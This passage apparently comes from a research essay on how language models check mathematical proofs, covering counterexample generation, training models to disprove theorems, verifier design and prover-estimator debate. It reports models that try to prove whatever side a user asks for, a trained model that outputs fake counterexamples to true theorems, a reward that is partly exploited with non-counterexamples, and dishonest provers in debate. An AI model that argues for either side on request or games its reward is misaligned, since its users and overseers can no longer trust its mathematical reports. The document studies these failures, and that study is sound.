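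Of the models' counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed review, the reviewing model classed about 60% as ones a specialist would have on a standard list, such as a network with a single point or the trivial group, which has only one element. By the third attempt, 5 of the 6 counterexamples needed a less obvious construction. The reviewing model also judged that many of the early ones exploited loose wording in the conjecture, using a case its author had probably never meant to include. Such a counterexample refutes the conjecture as written but may tell the author nothing about the mathematics, a problem Lakatos's pupils also had with the cylinder.

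A model's willingness to prove a false statement is also weak evidence of how well it can judge the statement. In *BrokenMath* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B tended to try to prove false statements when told to. When told to prove the opposite, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, so the side it took depended on the request.

This suggests a simple consistency check, which is to ask a model to prove a statement in one session and its negation in another. If it produces a complete argument in both, at least one is wrong, and nobody has to read either to know that. The experiment in *BrokenMath* recorded what the model attempted but didn't use contradictions in this way. The check would fail whenever the model didn't complete one of the arguments, as often happened with GPT-6 Astra.

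### What a direct test would need

None of these studies gives a model a flawed proof and scores it on finding a false statement that the same reasoning would prove. The False Lemma Verifier tests special cases of lemmas, but Naik and colleagues scored it on whether it found the known error. None of the studies directly tests whether models check for unused hypotheses or parallel arguments.

A test question could give the model the modern version of Cauchy's sum theorem, which assumes uniform convergence, with Cauchy's 1821 proof, which never uses that assumption. The theorem is true, so the model can't refute it. The right objection is that the proof would also work for any convergent series of continuous functions, and the sine series is a counterexample to that more general claim. A matching question would give the repaired proof, which does use uniform convergence, so the same objection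 would be a false alarm.

Cauchy's theorem is certainly in models' training data, so a real test would need less familiar material. It might use collections of true theorems that become false when a hypothesis is removed. A tester could ask a model to prove the false version, then present the result as a proof of the original theorem. Unless the proof assumes the missing hypothesis without stating it, it is a bad proof of a true theorem. A program could then score the objection, since the model being tested need only name the unused hypothesis and give a counterexample to the theorem without it. Someone would still have to read the proofs to exclude those that rely on the hypothesis.

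Parallel arguments are harder to score because the examiner has to decide whether the reasoning carries over. The easiest questions would change one number. A model could receive the argument that 3 divides n and, in a separate session, the same text with 4 in place of 3. If it accepts both, it isn't checking what the argument depends on. A model that accepts only the version with 3 should be able to cite the fact about primes that it used to fill the gap. For pairs like 3SAT and XORSAT, an expert would need to write out the parallel argument.

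A test of any such check needs both wrong proofs and correct proofs of similar difficulty and style. It would then give the first measurements of how often the check catches wrong proofs and how often it flags correct ones.

### Training on counterexamples

Two studies have trained models to refute false theorems. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its training problems from theorems that already have Lean proofs. Suppose a theorem says that every object satisfying H₁ and H₂ also satisfies C. Lean first removes any hypothesis that the proof doesn't use. The researchers then delete H₁ and ask the model for an object that satisfies H₂ but not C. The model must also prove in Lean that its example works.

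Deleting hypotheses in this way gave about 575,000 problems. Some have no solution, because a hypothesis that one proof uses may still be unnecessary for the theorem. Others are so hard that the model would almost never earn a reward, so Li and colleagues also give it partial credit for proving that its example violates H₁, even if it can't prove the rest. Any counterexample must violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it and C would hold. After training, the model's success rate on the first try was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest model they compared it with.

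Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, also deleted hypotheses, but checked the answers with short Python programs. They also examined how training affected the model's judgement of *true* theorems. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways. The first was to imitate ready-made counterexamples. The other two added reinforcement learning to this, in which the model tries many answers and a program rewards the good ones.

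| Training | Counterexamples found, of 201 false statements | True theorems recognised, of 347 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Imitation | 35% | 0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Reward for violating the conclusion only | 50% | 65% |

Imitation hardly improved the model's search for counterexamples, and it badly damaged its ability to recognise true theorems. When asked directly whether a theorem was true or false, the model called 70% of the true ones false. One of these was about limits of continuous functions. As a counterexample, the model gave the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1, whose limit jumps at x = 1. They are a standard exception to careless versions of the theorem, much like the one Abel found for Cauchy's, but they don't satisfy the convergence condition that this theorem assumes. The model had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample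 whether or not the theorem was false.

The two rewards differ in how they treat giving up. All the training statements were false, so giving up was never the right answer. Partial credit gave a readable wrong answer at least 0.10 and penalised giving up by 0.20, so a readable guess always scored higher. Under the simpler reward, both scored zero, and the model learned to give up when it had no good candidate. It then recognised 65% of the true theorems while giving up on only 10% of the false statements, so it was distinguishing between them and not just giving up more often. The drop to 0% under imitation also appeared in a second family of models.

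The simpler reward has a weakness too. Under the formula that Zouak and colleagues give, it rewards any object that violates the conclusion, even one that also violates a remaining hypothesis and so isn't a counterexample. Roughly one in ten answers from the model with this reward was of that kind. The models were also small, and nobody yet knows whether the two rewards affect large models as they did these.

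Imitation doesn't always do this damage. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an even smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a larger model's answers to almost 6,000 questions drawn from older papers. It became 10.6 percentage points better at telling true statements from false ones. Their questions weren't all requests for counterexamples, which probably explains the difference.

### Whether the checks are learnable

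The best argument that models can learn these checks is that the training material is easy to produce. Deleting hypotheses from theorems produces hundreds of thousands of candidate false statements, and a program can confirm a proposed counterexample in a fraction of a second. But confirming that a statement is false takes longer than generating it. Zouak and colleagues started with 18,262 weakened theorems and kept only 4,707.

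When a theorem is known to be false, we can also label every attempted proof of it as wrong without finding the bad step. BrokenArXiv already relies on this, since the model that grades the answers only has to recognise a claimed proof, not follow the mathematics. One could train a verifier in the same way, by rewarding it for rejecting proofs of false theorems and accepting proofs that Lean has confirmed.

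But a verifier trained like this might learn to judge whether the theorem is true and ignore the proof. It then couldn't be relied on to catch a bad proof of a true theorem, such as Kempe's, or most failed proofs that P and NP differ. The construction with restored hypotheses would help, because it produces bad proofs of true theorems. But it only covers arguments that fail to use something they need, and we don't know what share of real errors are like this.

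Real examples of failed research-level proofs are scarce. Sun had 10 invalid proofs, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited 8, all from an older model. The largest collection of expert labels that Recchia and colleagues describe has 800,000 human judgements, but they concern single steps in solutions to competition problems, so training on them teaches step-by-step checking. Teaching a model to object to a proof because it would imply something false would require examples that record the false statement each failed argument would imply, and experts seldom write that down.

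Rewards may also teach a verifier the wrong cues. If only one in a thousand claimed solutions to famous problems is right, a verifier that rejects them all unread is correct 99.9% of the time. A verifier might also learn to rely on wording. Each of the eight proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited depended on an inadequately justified claim. Their tool looks for phrases such as "standard argument" and asks a model whether the sentence hides a gap. It found real gaps in four of the proofs and nothing in the other four, where the unjustified step used no such phrase. A verifier that learned to react to these phrases would miss those four, and authors could get a flawed proof past it by deleting a few words.

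Some of the judgement critics use may not be in any text, because an expert who calls a theorem too strong is often drawing on failed attempts that nobody published. Such judgements also go out of date. A model trained on what complexity theorists wrote before October 2026 would probably distrust any 3SAT algorithm that, for every constant c > 0, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for large enough n, and so would wrongly flag OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

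These difficulties affect some checks more than others. Models already find special cases, and training makes them better at it. Training material for unused hypotheses looks feasible to make, but nobody in these studies has tried it. The evidence is weakest for the checks that use parallel arguments or consequences that are too strong.

### Stating a probability instead of an error

Like a critic with a global objection, a model may be able to tell that an argument fails without being able to say where. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a contest that allows for this. One model, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each a probability but doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about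 right. The contest continues with that claim until a human can judge the last one directly. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the method, explains that a dishonest prover gains almost nothing on average, because an estimator with similar computing power can choose probabilities whose errors the prover can't predict better than chance. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Long proofs usually aren't stable, because small doubts about each step add up. If each of 500 steps has a 98.6% chance of being right, given the earlier ones, the chance that all are right is about 0.1%, but at 99.99% per step it is 95%. Beth Barnes, who first described the problem of arguments whose flaw neither side can find, praised the theoretical work in a comment on the post.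 But she noted that the stability condition seems to exclude any proof that needs all its steps to be correct, and she doesn't think the result should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.
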